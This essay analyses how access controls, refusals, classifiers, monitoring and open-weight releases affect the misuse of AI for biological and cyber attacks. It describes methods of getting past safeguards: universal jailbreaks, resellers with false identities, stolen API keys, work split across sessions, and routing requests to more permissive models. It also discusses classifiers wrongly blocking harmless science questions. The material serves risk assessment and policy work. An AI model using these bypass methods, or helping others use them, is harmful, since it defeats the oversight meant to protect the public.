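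Planning an attack is a step between answering questions about weapons and carrying out the attack. In trials with Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, 2.53 times the internet-only group's 25%. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, averaged 42%.

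These plans were better, but according to Anthropic, every participant in the Opus 4 trial still made critical errors. A single critical error can end an attempt, so a score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success. Written plans also don't show how hard it would be to get the materials and do the laboratory work, or whether the person would keep going.

Anthropic points out that a 2023 experiment with a similar design found no significant difference between plans written with and without models. By mid-2025, models helped a good deal with planning, but their help with laboratory work remained modest at best.

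This difference makes sense because someone in a laboratory has to carry out each answer as an instruction, and a single mistake can ruin weeks of work, whereas a wrong answer on a written test loses only one mark. For novices using mid-2025 models, the evidence supports premise 2 for planning but not for completing the laboratory work.

### Newer models and trained people

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested people with 2026 models. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to a post by one of its co-authors for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading written test of biology skills. The main shortage is of people who can run trials.

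Tests of the models alone give some idea of what has changed since 2025. The leading models match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with software. In one demonstration, a model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully carried out a common procedure. Such automation could reduce the need for manual skill, though an attacker would have to get access to a robot.

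Models do worse on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a harder test that requires complete, workable designs for molecular cloning, the kind of task on which the 2025 models misled novices. GPT-6 Astra did best, but scored only 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the tasks that involved writing a procedure. It rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. More often it left out something an experienced scientist would include, such as a control (a comparison that shows whether an experiment has worked).

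Given ten attempts at each of the 50 procedure-writing tasks, Astra produced at least one working answer for 36 of them (72%), compared with 27% for a single attempt. A person who could recognize a working answer would therefore get far more from the model than one who could not. The test's designers warn that current systems are convincing enough to mislead the users most likely to rely on them. Astra may well avoid the particular mistakes seen in 2025 and still give a novice a plausible procedure that fails.

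Judging real results is a separate skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that require models to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI designed them because tests built on the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of daily laboratory work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but models still fall short in some areas. A model that interprets such data well could take over some of the troubleshooting that normally requires years of experience.

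This suggests that a trained person may gain more from AI than a novice, because they can ask precise questions, notice a missing control and carry out a corrected procedure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to test its suggestions in the laboratory. METR calls for trials with teams of experts but warns that these trials would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success at new research is harder to define, and the work would need closer supervision.

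Without such trials, the public has to rely heavily on developers' own judgements. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns whether a model could give individuals or small groups with limited resources significant help with known weapons. CB-2 concerns better-equipped attackers, such as a team with expert backing, and new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

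Anthropic treats its most capable models as having reached CB-1, and has given them stronger safeguards since Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that they would help people make weapons. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached CB-2, because it thought the model could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new weapons or give novices enough help to do so. It called the risk low but substantially uncertain.

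The CB-1 judgement is partly a precaution. Anthropic's planning trial produced a factor of 2.53, below the company's threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards. The company did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6; it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, to find out whether they need the stronger safeguards. Anthropic admits it does not know how far its test results carry over to someone working on a real project for months.

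The CB-2 judgement about Opus 4.6 soon became dated, because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview only two months later. The newer model's better results in cyber tests do not directly show that it is more capable in biology, but they are a reason not to assume that the judgement holds for Opus 4.6's successors.

### Checks outside the model

The Active Site participants found the DNA they needed in the laboratory's inventory. An attacker who wanted to build a virus from its genetic code would usually have to buy the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping. Anthropic welcomed the US government's 2025 plan to strengthen this screening.

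Screening lowers m, the chance of getting the material, while restricting a model lowers a, the chance of getting its help. If screening cut the attacker's chance of getting the material in the invented biology case from 30% to 15%, the chance of success would halve, from 3.3 to about 1.7 in a thousand with the model restricted, and from 9 to 4.5 in a thousand without the restriction. Screening would protect equally well against someone who had got around a closed model's safeguards, someone running an open-weight model at home, and an expert who needed no model.

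The protection has gaps. An attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen, and a model might help a buyer appear legitimate. Some routes avoid screening altogether. Olvera notes that different organisms involve different steps, and an agent collected from nature may need no made-to-order DNA.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is wary of rushing to regulate new technologies and would rather make weapons programmes harder to sustain. She favours export controls because they force a secret programme to buy equipment from several sources. The pieces may not work well together, and its staff may lack the skills to fix them. She also wants the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, to include on-site inspections. Even an inspection that finds nothing can lead a programme to destroy its stocks or move them, and changes in their surroundings easily damage biological agents.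 These measures would mainly hinder states and organised groups, since a lone attacker with a small laboratory would have less equipment to import and would be harder to find.

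## Gated access and safeguards on closed models

Every attacker in the cyber cases got help from a closed model despite its safeguards. These cases show that access restrictions can fail but not how often, because attackers who give up at the first refusal seldom appear in threat reports. The attackers also used Anthropic's ordinary models, and developers now protect their most capable models more heavily. Premise 3, that restrictions keep attackers from getting a model's help, therefore needs a closer test. It concerns *a* in the earlier formula, the chance that an attacker gets a model that will help.

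Gated access and safeguards give a developer five chances to stop an attacker, but each also has a downside for people who mean no harm.

| Layer | What it costs an attacker | What it costs a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | A false identity, a stolen credential or a helper inside | Paperwork, less privacy, possible exclusion |
| Refusals | Time to find a way round them | Refused or thinner answers |
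| Classifiers | More time, and more chances of detection | Blocked or interrupted work |
| Monitoring | Effort to disguise the purpose | A company that stores and may read the work |
| Bans | A new account | Loss of service after a mistake |

A well-funded group can pay most of the costs in the middle column, while a novice working alone may not know how.

### Who gets in

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, under its Project Glasswing initiative. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* describes the initiative as limited access to advanced security tools for organisations that include major technology vendors. Apple and Goldman Sachs were among the partners, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). Security professionals can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber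 Verification Program to do work that the safeguards on its ordinary models would otherwise block.

OpenAI instead offers different levels of access to a single model. It rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the public gets a version with strict safeguards. A small group of testers gets the advanced cyber capabilities first, and more defenders follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Mathrubhumi, the wider Daybreak programme is intended for vetted cyber-defence organisations, infrastructure maintainers and security researchers. Some of OpenAI's published cyber results describe what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access, so they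 overstate what an attacker could get from an ordinary account.

Measures that hinder misuse, including restrictions of this kind, usually hinder good uses too. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, and say it tends to be worse for measures that limit a capability itself. They would rather limit the harm afterwards or punish the culprit where that is enough. They think limits on capabilities are most justified when the possible harm is especially serious, other measures would not be enough alone, and the limits can be narrow.

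Vetting can make the limits narrower, because it lets a developer help defenders while still refusing attackers.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains why the wording of a request isn't enough to tell legitimate users from malicious ones. A question about how antibodies recognise a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Any rule based on wording alone will turn away some researchers and help some attackers. An attacker can also claim a harmless purpose, which a model can't verify from the conversation.

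Wybitul proposes sorting a model's answers by subject and checking the user's credentials before releasing sensitive ones. Everyday answers would require no credentials. For answers on advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity, an institution would have to confirm that the user works there. The model would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone. Sorting by subject would also hinder an attacker who splits a harmful question into innocent-looking parts, because the parts would fall under the same restricted subject.

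The scheme depends on recognising the subject reliably. A separate classifier is usually smaller than the model it checks, so an attacker may be able to word a request in a way that the model can interpret but the classifier cannot. Wybitul suggests training a small component inside the model to hold the restricted knowledge, and triggering the credential check whenever the model uses that component. The underlying training method has produced promising results in smaller models, but nobody has shown that it works in a large one.

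### Who is left out

Wybitul accepts that credentials would reduce privacy, create unequal access and inconvenience people whose questions the system misclassifies. Even with good reasons, an independent researcher would have trouble qualifying without an institution to vouch for them.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI argues that advanced models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them. A limited release gives some defenders that head start. When a large vendor fixes a flaw in widely used software, smaller users benefit too. But a small organisation may be vulnerable because of how it set up its own network, which no vendor will check. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. If attackers get a comparable model before these organisations do, the limited release will have given the head start to defenders who needed it less.

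Anthropic also restricts access by country and does not support use of its models from China, Russia or Iran. It recently examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule based on location is easy to state, but it excludes many people to stop a few. These researchers were using Claude anyway, so the rule had burdened them without keeping them out.

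### False identities, stolen keys and a contractor

A reseller can turn one false identity into access for many people. Anthropic describes an account that someone opened with a randomly generated email address and routed through US servers to hide its origin. The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Those customers only had to find a reseller, which takes much less skill than creating a convincing identity or defeating a classifier.

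Stolen credentials are harder to detect because they belong to real customers. Companies connect their software to a model with an API key, a long password that identifies the account. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole such keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting customers offers little protection against this, because the thief uses an account that has already been vetted. If a security firm had permission to use a model's advanced cyber capabilities, a thief with its key might be able to use them too.

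Developers can respond with further checks. Anthropic says it may demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail to provide it. This makes false accounts harder to maintain, though someone using a stolen key may show neither sign.

The most serious reported breach of gated access involved Mythos Preview. On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online channel about unreleased AI models had been using it regularly. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information leaked from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to guess where to find the model. The group had reportedly used the model since its release, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when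 the story appeared.

Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. The evidence for the breach therefore comes from Bloomberg, and the claim that the group did no harm seems to come partly from the group itself.

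If the account is accurate, the group bypassed Anthropic's vetting because none of its members had to apply. The approved partners and contractors employ many people, any of whom might let someone else in. Suppose that 5,000 people can reach a gated model and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a given year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. With 500 people, it would be about 5%. Admitting more defenders therefore makes access fairer but less secure. There is no sign that the group copied the model's weights, so Anthropic should still have been able to cut off the group's access.

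### What the model refuses and what classifiers block

A person who gets an account still has to get past the model's refusals. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made five would have a 36% chance of getting help at least once with Astra and a 93% chance with Sol. The improvement is large, but a 36% chance would not deter a determined actor.

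The real odds may be better or worse than in these tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that protect the public service, so an actual attacker would face more obstacles. But the fixed set of test prompts came from programs that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models, which makes those models look weak by comparison. OpenAI took half of each set from an attacker it had not used in training, which reduced the risk that Astra had merely learned to recognise its usual attackers.

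A second kind of test more closely imitates a determined attacker. An automated attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt, which is a suitable standard because an attacker may need only one success. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk.

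Classifiers add protection, but their mistakes mainly affect innocent people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of malicious requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. About 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

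A good classifier can therefore still draw complaints about excessive caution. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It warned that they could interrupt defensive security work, long-running tasks, and work with no obvious connection to security.

In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) put 73 harmless science questions to several models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly blocked three of them, including questions about storing protein samples and about general bacterial growth. One person wrote and scored the questions, so the exact rate means little, but the examples show that safeguards can block ordinary questions. On a separate set of borderline questions, models from different developers differed in which ones they answered, so a person refused by one model could have turned to another.

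### Six hours, seven hours and what they measure

AISI tests safeguards by having experts look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the experts had found one in every system they had tested. The answers they obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

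The time needed to defeat safeguards rose sharply in the best cases. AISI compared the protection against biological misuse in two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer for the second. But a novice might defeat the first, because someone else had already found the weakness.

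The progress was uneven. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI often found it much easier to get forbidden answers about other subjects. Some recent systems still gave way to basic, widely available attacks. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks the time and money a developer spends on safeguards matter most. Stronger safeguards are therefore largely a developer's choice, and a company under pressure to release quickly could choose weaker ones.

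Results from 2026 suggest that cyber safeguards can still be broken. OpenAI described the safeguards on GPT-5.5, released that spring, as its strongest to date. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also puts the time at about six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card.

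The seven-hour test was about biology and the six-hour test was about hacking, so the fall from seven hours to six does not mean that safeguards got worse. OpenAI's published improvements for Astra do not show whether safeguards are getting better or worse either, because they are refusal rates, which nobody can convert into hours of expert work.

Even if a universal jailbreak took much longer to find, that would only delay misuse, because the jailbreak can be reused and shared with people who could not have found it themselves. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,400, or $14 each if a hundred people share the result. An organised group prepared to spend months on an attack could easily afford this.

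How long the attack keeps working matters just as much. Suppose that an attacker takes T days to find a jailbreak, that it works for L days before the developer repairs it, and that the attacker then starts again. The share of the time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

L / (T + L)

If an attacker takes one day to find a jailbreak and the developer takes six to fix it, the attacker has the model's help 86% of the time. If the developer fixes it within a day, the share falls to 50%. With a one-day fix, the search would have to take ten days for the share to fall to 9%. The hours a red team spends measure only the search time, T. An attacker outside a test also has to avoid being banned during the search, which could make the real T longer.

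Delay can still be valuable. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn that a capability exists and when attackers can easily use it. Developers can use that time to repair software, and governments can strengthen other defences. The buffer shrinks because building a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, and eventually someone will build one with weaker safeguards or none. Seven hours is too short for these preparations, but a developer could create a useful delay by continually finding and repairing jailbreaks, so that attackers have to start over many times. AISI and the developers do some of this work before criminals find the jailbreaks. AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 uncovered dozens of weaknesses.

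### What monitoring finds and what a ban achieves

When refusals and classifiers fail, the developer may still notice a pattern across many conversations. Anthropic identified a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude in place of software engineers to develop guided rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through, partly because members hid the software's purpose and split the work across separate sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, and when the test apparently failed, it asked Claude within hours to help find out why.

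Anthropic banned the accounts it connected with the group and passed information to others who might act on it. By then, the group had built simulation software that works without Claude. A ban can stop further help, but the group keeps the software and anything its members have learned.

Bans also do not always last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts associated with a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where it isn't available, and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic. The operator restored access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. In the formula above, those days are the time the attacker spent searching for a new way in. Anthropic needed a new investigation to find it.

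Monitoring is also limited by zero data retention, under which nobody stores the content of some business customers' conversations with Claude. A law firm or a hospital may have good reasons to want this. The platform used such a service to hide what its customers were asking, and some of them were still reaching Claude that way after the bans. Better monitoring would therefore mean less confidentiality for legitimate customers.

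David Stiefel, a biosecurity specialist, is more hopeful in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He considers the risks manageable and is encouraged that Anthropic detected the attempts it describes, disrupted them and used them to improve its safeguards. Anthropic deserves credit for its openness, since it says no other company has published this kind of evidence about biology. But a list of detected cases cannot show how many others went undetected, and the platform operator's quick return suggests that disruption is sometimes only temporary.

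### Five scientists' projects

Anthropic presents five cases in which people bypassed its regional restrictions and used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

The first came to light when a classifier blocked a request from the covert platform. A scientist wanted help with a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work can help vaccine developers. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic found that its classifier had blocked every exchange associated with the request. The platform's developer later routed sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive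 models, while Claude continued to help edit the project's documents.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judges that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The safeguards did not stop the project, but they probably reduced how much Claude helped it.

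The third project concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox. One of the reseller's customers had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. But knowing which gene helps a virus resist the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve that ability or transfer it to another virus.

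The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims such as new painkillers. One built a system that could generate either medicines or paralysing compounds. The other worked on a state research programme and told Claude to describe certain proteins vaguely in progress reports. The classifier hardly interfered with either project. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these researchers were trained scientists studying new compounds.

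None of the five cases proves intent to cause harm, so they may not count as misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition, which requires intent. Secrecy about a protein might mean that a weapons programme is hiding something, or that a laboratory is protecting a discovery from competitors. Even the scientists might not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

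Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support half of that conclusion, because they show that a classifier cannot judge purpose from content, as Wybitul argued. But they also raise doubts about his remedy, because several of these people appear to have held genuine positions at research institutions, which is what he would ask for. By confirming their employment, Anthropic would have learned where they worked but little about their purpose. It would then have had to decide which institutes and governments to trust, which a private company has no special competence to do. Any rule strict enough to exclude all five would also exclude many colleagues who do ordinary medical research.

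A trusted-user programme would still let Anthropic identify its users and question them before helping, instead of piecing together the facts from anonymous accounts afterwards.

### Why the gated models are missing from the misuse cases

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved a Mythos-class model or Claude Fable, the most capable model Anthropic offers to the general public. That case was an attempt at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. The target appears to have been Fable, since Anthropic says it observed no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. So no known case in the report involves a gated model.

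The small number of users may be enough to explain the absence of reported cases, so that absence doesn't show that the gate works. Suppose one user in 100,000 misuses a model seriously enough to appear in such a report. Ten million users of an ordinary model would produce about 100 cases. Five thousand users of a gated model would produce 0.05 on average, so there would most likely be none even if Anthropic had picked its partners at random.

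A gate protects the public partly by keeping the number of users small. But developers plan to admit more people, so it matters whether the protection comes from small numbers or from good vetting. With 500,000 users, the same rate would produce five cases unless vetting kept dangerous people out, and the record so far provides almost no evidence about whether it does.

Fable allows a better comparison because it is open to the public, so its absence is harder to attribute to a small number of users. There is some direct evidence that its safeguards made a difference. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities and gave up after the safeguards spoiled their results. They turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. The bird flu researcher also ended up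 using weaker models because of the classifiers on the better ones.

Fable's absence may have other explanations. It came out during 2026, so attackers had only part of the nine months to misuse it, and investigators had less time to catch them. Many attackers may also have had little reason to struggle with Fable, because the ordinary models were good enough to break into companies and steal their data.

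Misuse may also have gone undetected. If Bloomberg's account is right, outsiders used Mythos Preview regularly from its release until a journalist wrote about them. They reportedly did nothing malicious, which would explain why they are not among Anthropic's cases, but a more hostile group might have been equally hard to notice. Stolen keys and zero data retention also make misuse harder to detect. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, and a cyberattack with Mythos would surely have qualified. If there was such an attack, it seems more likely that Anthropic did not know about it than that it deliberately left it out, though no outsider can check either possibility.

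The evidence is therefore stronger for safeguards than for vetting, and it mostly shows attackers moving to another model, as Zhipu's employees, the platform's virologists and the bird flu researcher all did. The bird flu researcher's substitute was much weaker than Anthropic's best models, so the restriction probably achieved a good deal. A restriction achieves little when the substitute is nearly as good, even if an expert would need many hours to defeat it.

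## Open-weight models, which have no gate

All the restrictions on closed models depend on users sending their requests to a computer that the developer or a partner controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, because copies stay in circulation. The model may still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

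In the earlier formula, *a* is the chance that an attacker gets a model that will help. If the attacker can run an open-weight model, *a* is close to 1. Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends on how useful these models are.

Developers of open-weight models train them to refuse, with mixed results. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) describes a pilot in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, gave the safest answers. Two other models, whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. A careful developer can apparently make an open-weight model about as cautious as a closed one, as long as users don't modify it.

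### Compared with what?

The usual argument for publishing weights is that a release adds little marginal risk, a concept for which Zhang cites a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. The marginal risk depends heavily on what the release is compared with.

Many current models can give a user more than a web search would. For each request, Tech Against Terrorism used a program to search the web and collect what a competent person might find in a similar time, then graded how much further the models' answers went. Of the 27 models, 15 went further at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. However, one answer was enough for a model to count, and nobody tested whether a reader could carry out the instructions.

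The case for releasing a new open-weight model is stronger when it is compared with open-weight models that are already available. In August 2025 OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, and studied how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harm. According to Zhang, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The study did not rule out that the release would add some biological capability, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

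These results support the release if the baseline is what people could already download. But they also show that, by the summer of 2025, anyone could download a model that came close to experts on that test. (It was a written test, however, and models gave novices much less help in the laboratory than on paper.)

A closed model is a fair baseline only to the extent that attackers can get it to help. If a closed model refuses 19 out of 20 attackers, an open-weight model of equal ability gives those 19 something new, even though it does not advance the state of the art.

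Comparing each release only with the best open-weight model already available can also hide a large total rise in risk. Suppose every developer accepts a release that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than 10% over that baseline. Ten releases could each pass that test and together multiply the risk by 2.6, and twenty could multiply it by 6.7. A developer can fairly argue that withholding the twentieth model would not undo the first nineteen, but this justifies only one company's decision and is a poor defence of a rule for all of them. A regulator could avoid the problem by also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date.

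Zhang notes that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in 2024, and AISI, in 2025, both recognised withholding the weights of the most advanced models as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is still no clear procedure for deciding when to withhold them. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report from mid-2025, proposes tiers, with more openness for models shown to be safe. It objects that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Tiers would work only if tests could establish that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who warns that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

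Marginal risk also leaves out the benefits of open-weight models. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its work as an attack. A vetted account might have solved that problem too, but a company may not have time to apply for one during an emergency. Some signatories also have a commercial interest in open-weight models, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them.

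### How many months behind

The estimated lag between open-weight and closed models has shrunk. CFG cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Zhang cites a later Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year. For cyber capabilities, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

In 2026, AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at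 cyber tasks even when it was new.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not try to get their best performance. It also warns that the open-weight models' progress so far does not predict whether they will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together (CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

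The lag depends on which of these results one uses. K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. That suggests a lag of about five months. In April, Mythos Preview became the first closed model to complete the attack, and the first open-weight model followed three to four months later, so the lag is shorter by that measure. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence, because it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

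On harder tasks, K3 was further behind. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

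Reports that the gap between open and closed models has closed often rely on easier tasks. Lawfare argues that it is already too late to contain the capabilities of open models, and cites an evaluation that found Kimi K2.5 competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with closed models released about two months earlier. The same evaluation found K2.5 weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, may have narrowed the gap on the hard tasks as well. Moonshot published its weights on 5 November 2026. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, includes a table of benchmark results that are apparently Moonshot's own. The table gives the model 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with 83% for Claude Fable 5.1, 91% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. This score may not be comparable with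 the July results, because government testers ran the July test and Moonshot apparently ran this one. If the two are comparable, an open-weight model would have almost reached the average of the top American models within four months.

### What a few months are worth

In the invented cyber case, an attacker succeeded 90% of the time with a capable model and 2% of the time without it, and one attacker in twenty got past the restriction on the model. The overall chance of success was about 6%, and lifting the restriction would have multiplied it by 14. Suppose an open-weight model then lets anyone succeed 45% of the time. The overall chance rises to 47%, and lifting the restriction on the closed model would multiply it by only 1.9. Once an open-weight model is as good as the closed one, the chance is 90% and the restriction has no effect.

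If the lag stays at four to seven months, restricting a new cyber capability keeps it from attackers for about that long. A determined actor, who by definition will spend months on an attack, might only need to wait for an open-weight model with the same capability.

The delay before open-weight models catch up still protects people. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If open-weight models follow the same curve four to seven months later, they can complete tasks 36% to 55% as long as the best closed models can. Attackers who rely on open-weight models would always lack the newest capabilities, but they would get each one within four to seven months.

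A few months' delay helps defenders more against some harms than others. A software company can find and fix many flaws in that time, although its customers also have to install the fixes. No government could develop and distribute vaccines against unknown agents in four months. The delay is therefore most useful for cyber defence. In biology, someone still has to carry out a model's advice in a laboratory, so technical difficulty gives more lasting protection than the delay does.

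The lag also affects how to interpret the Active Site trial, which used the best closed models of mid-2025. If open-weight models also trail by less than a year in biology, which the cyber results do not establish, a novice can now download a model as helpful as those the participants used. The trial's small and uncertain effect would then be an estimate of how much AI can already help people without any access controls.

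### What shortens the lag, and what slows an attacker

A developer that is behind can catch up faster by distilling a better model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers a US allegation that Moonshot did this with one of Anthropic's models.

Distillation may pass on some skills better than others, because a model can learn only from the answers the better model gives. If safeguards block most requests for cyberattacks, the copy may learn to program well without learning to attack well. That would fit K3's results and the failure of Zhipu's employees to extract Claude Fable's cyber capabilities. Safeguards on closed models may therefore slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones. But the Zhipu employees moved on to less protected models, so the length of the delay may depend on the developer that is slowest to protect its models.

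Cheaper computing also shortens the lag because more companies can afford to build a model of a given ability, and only one of them has to publish the weights.

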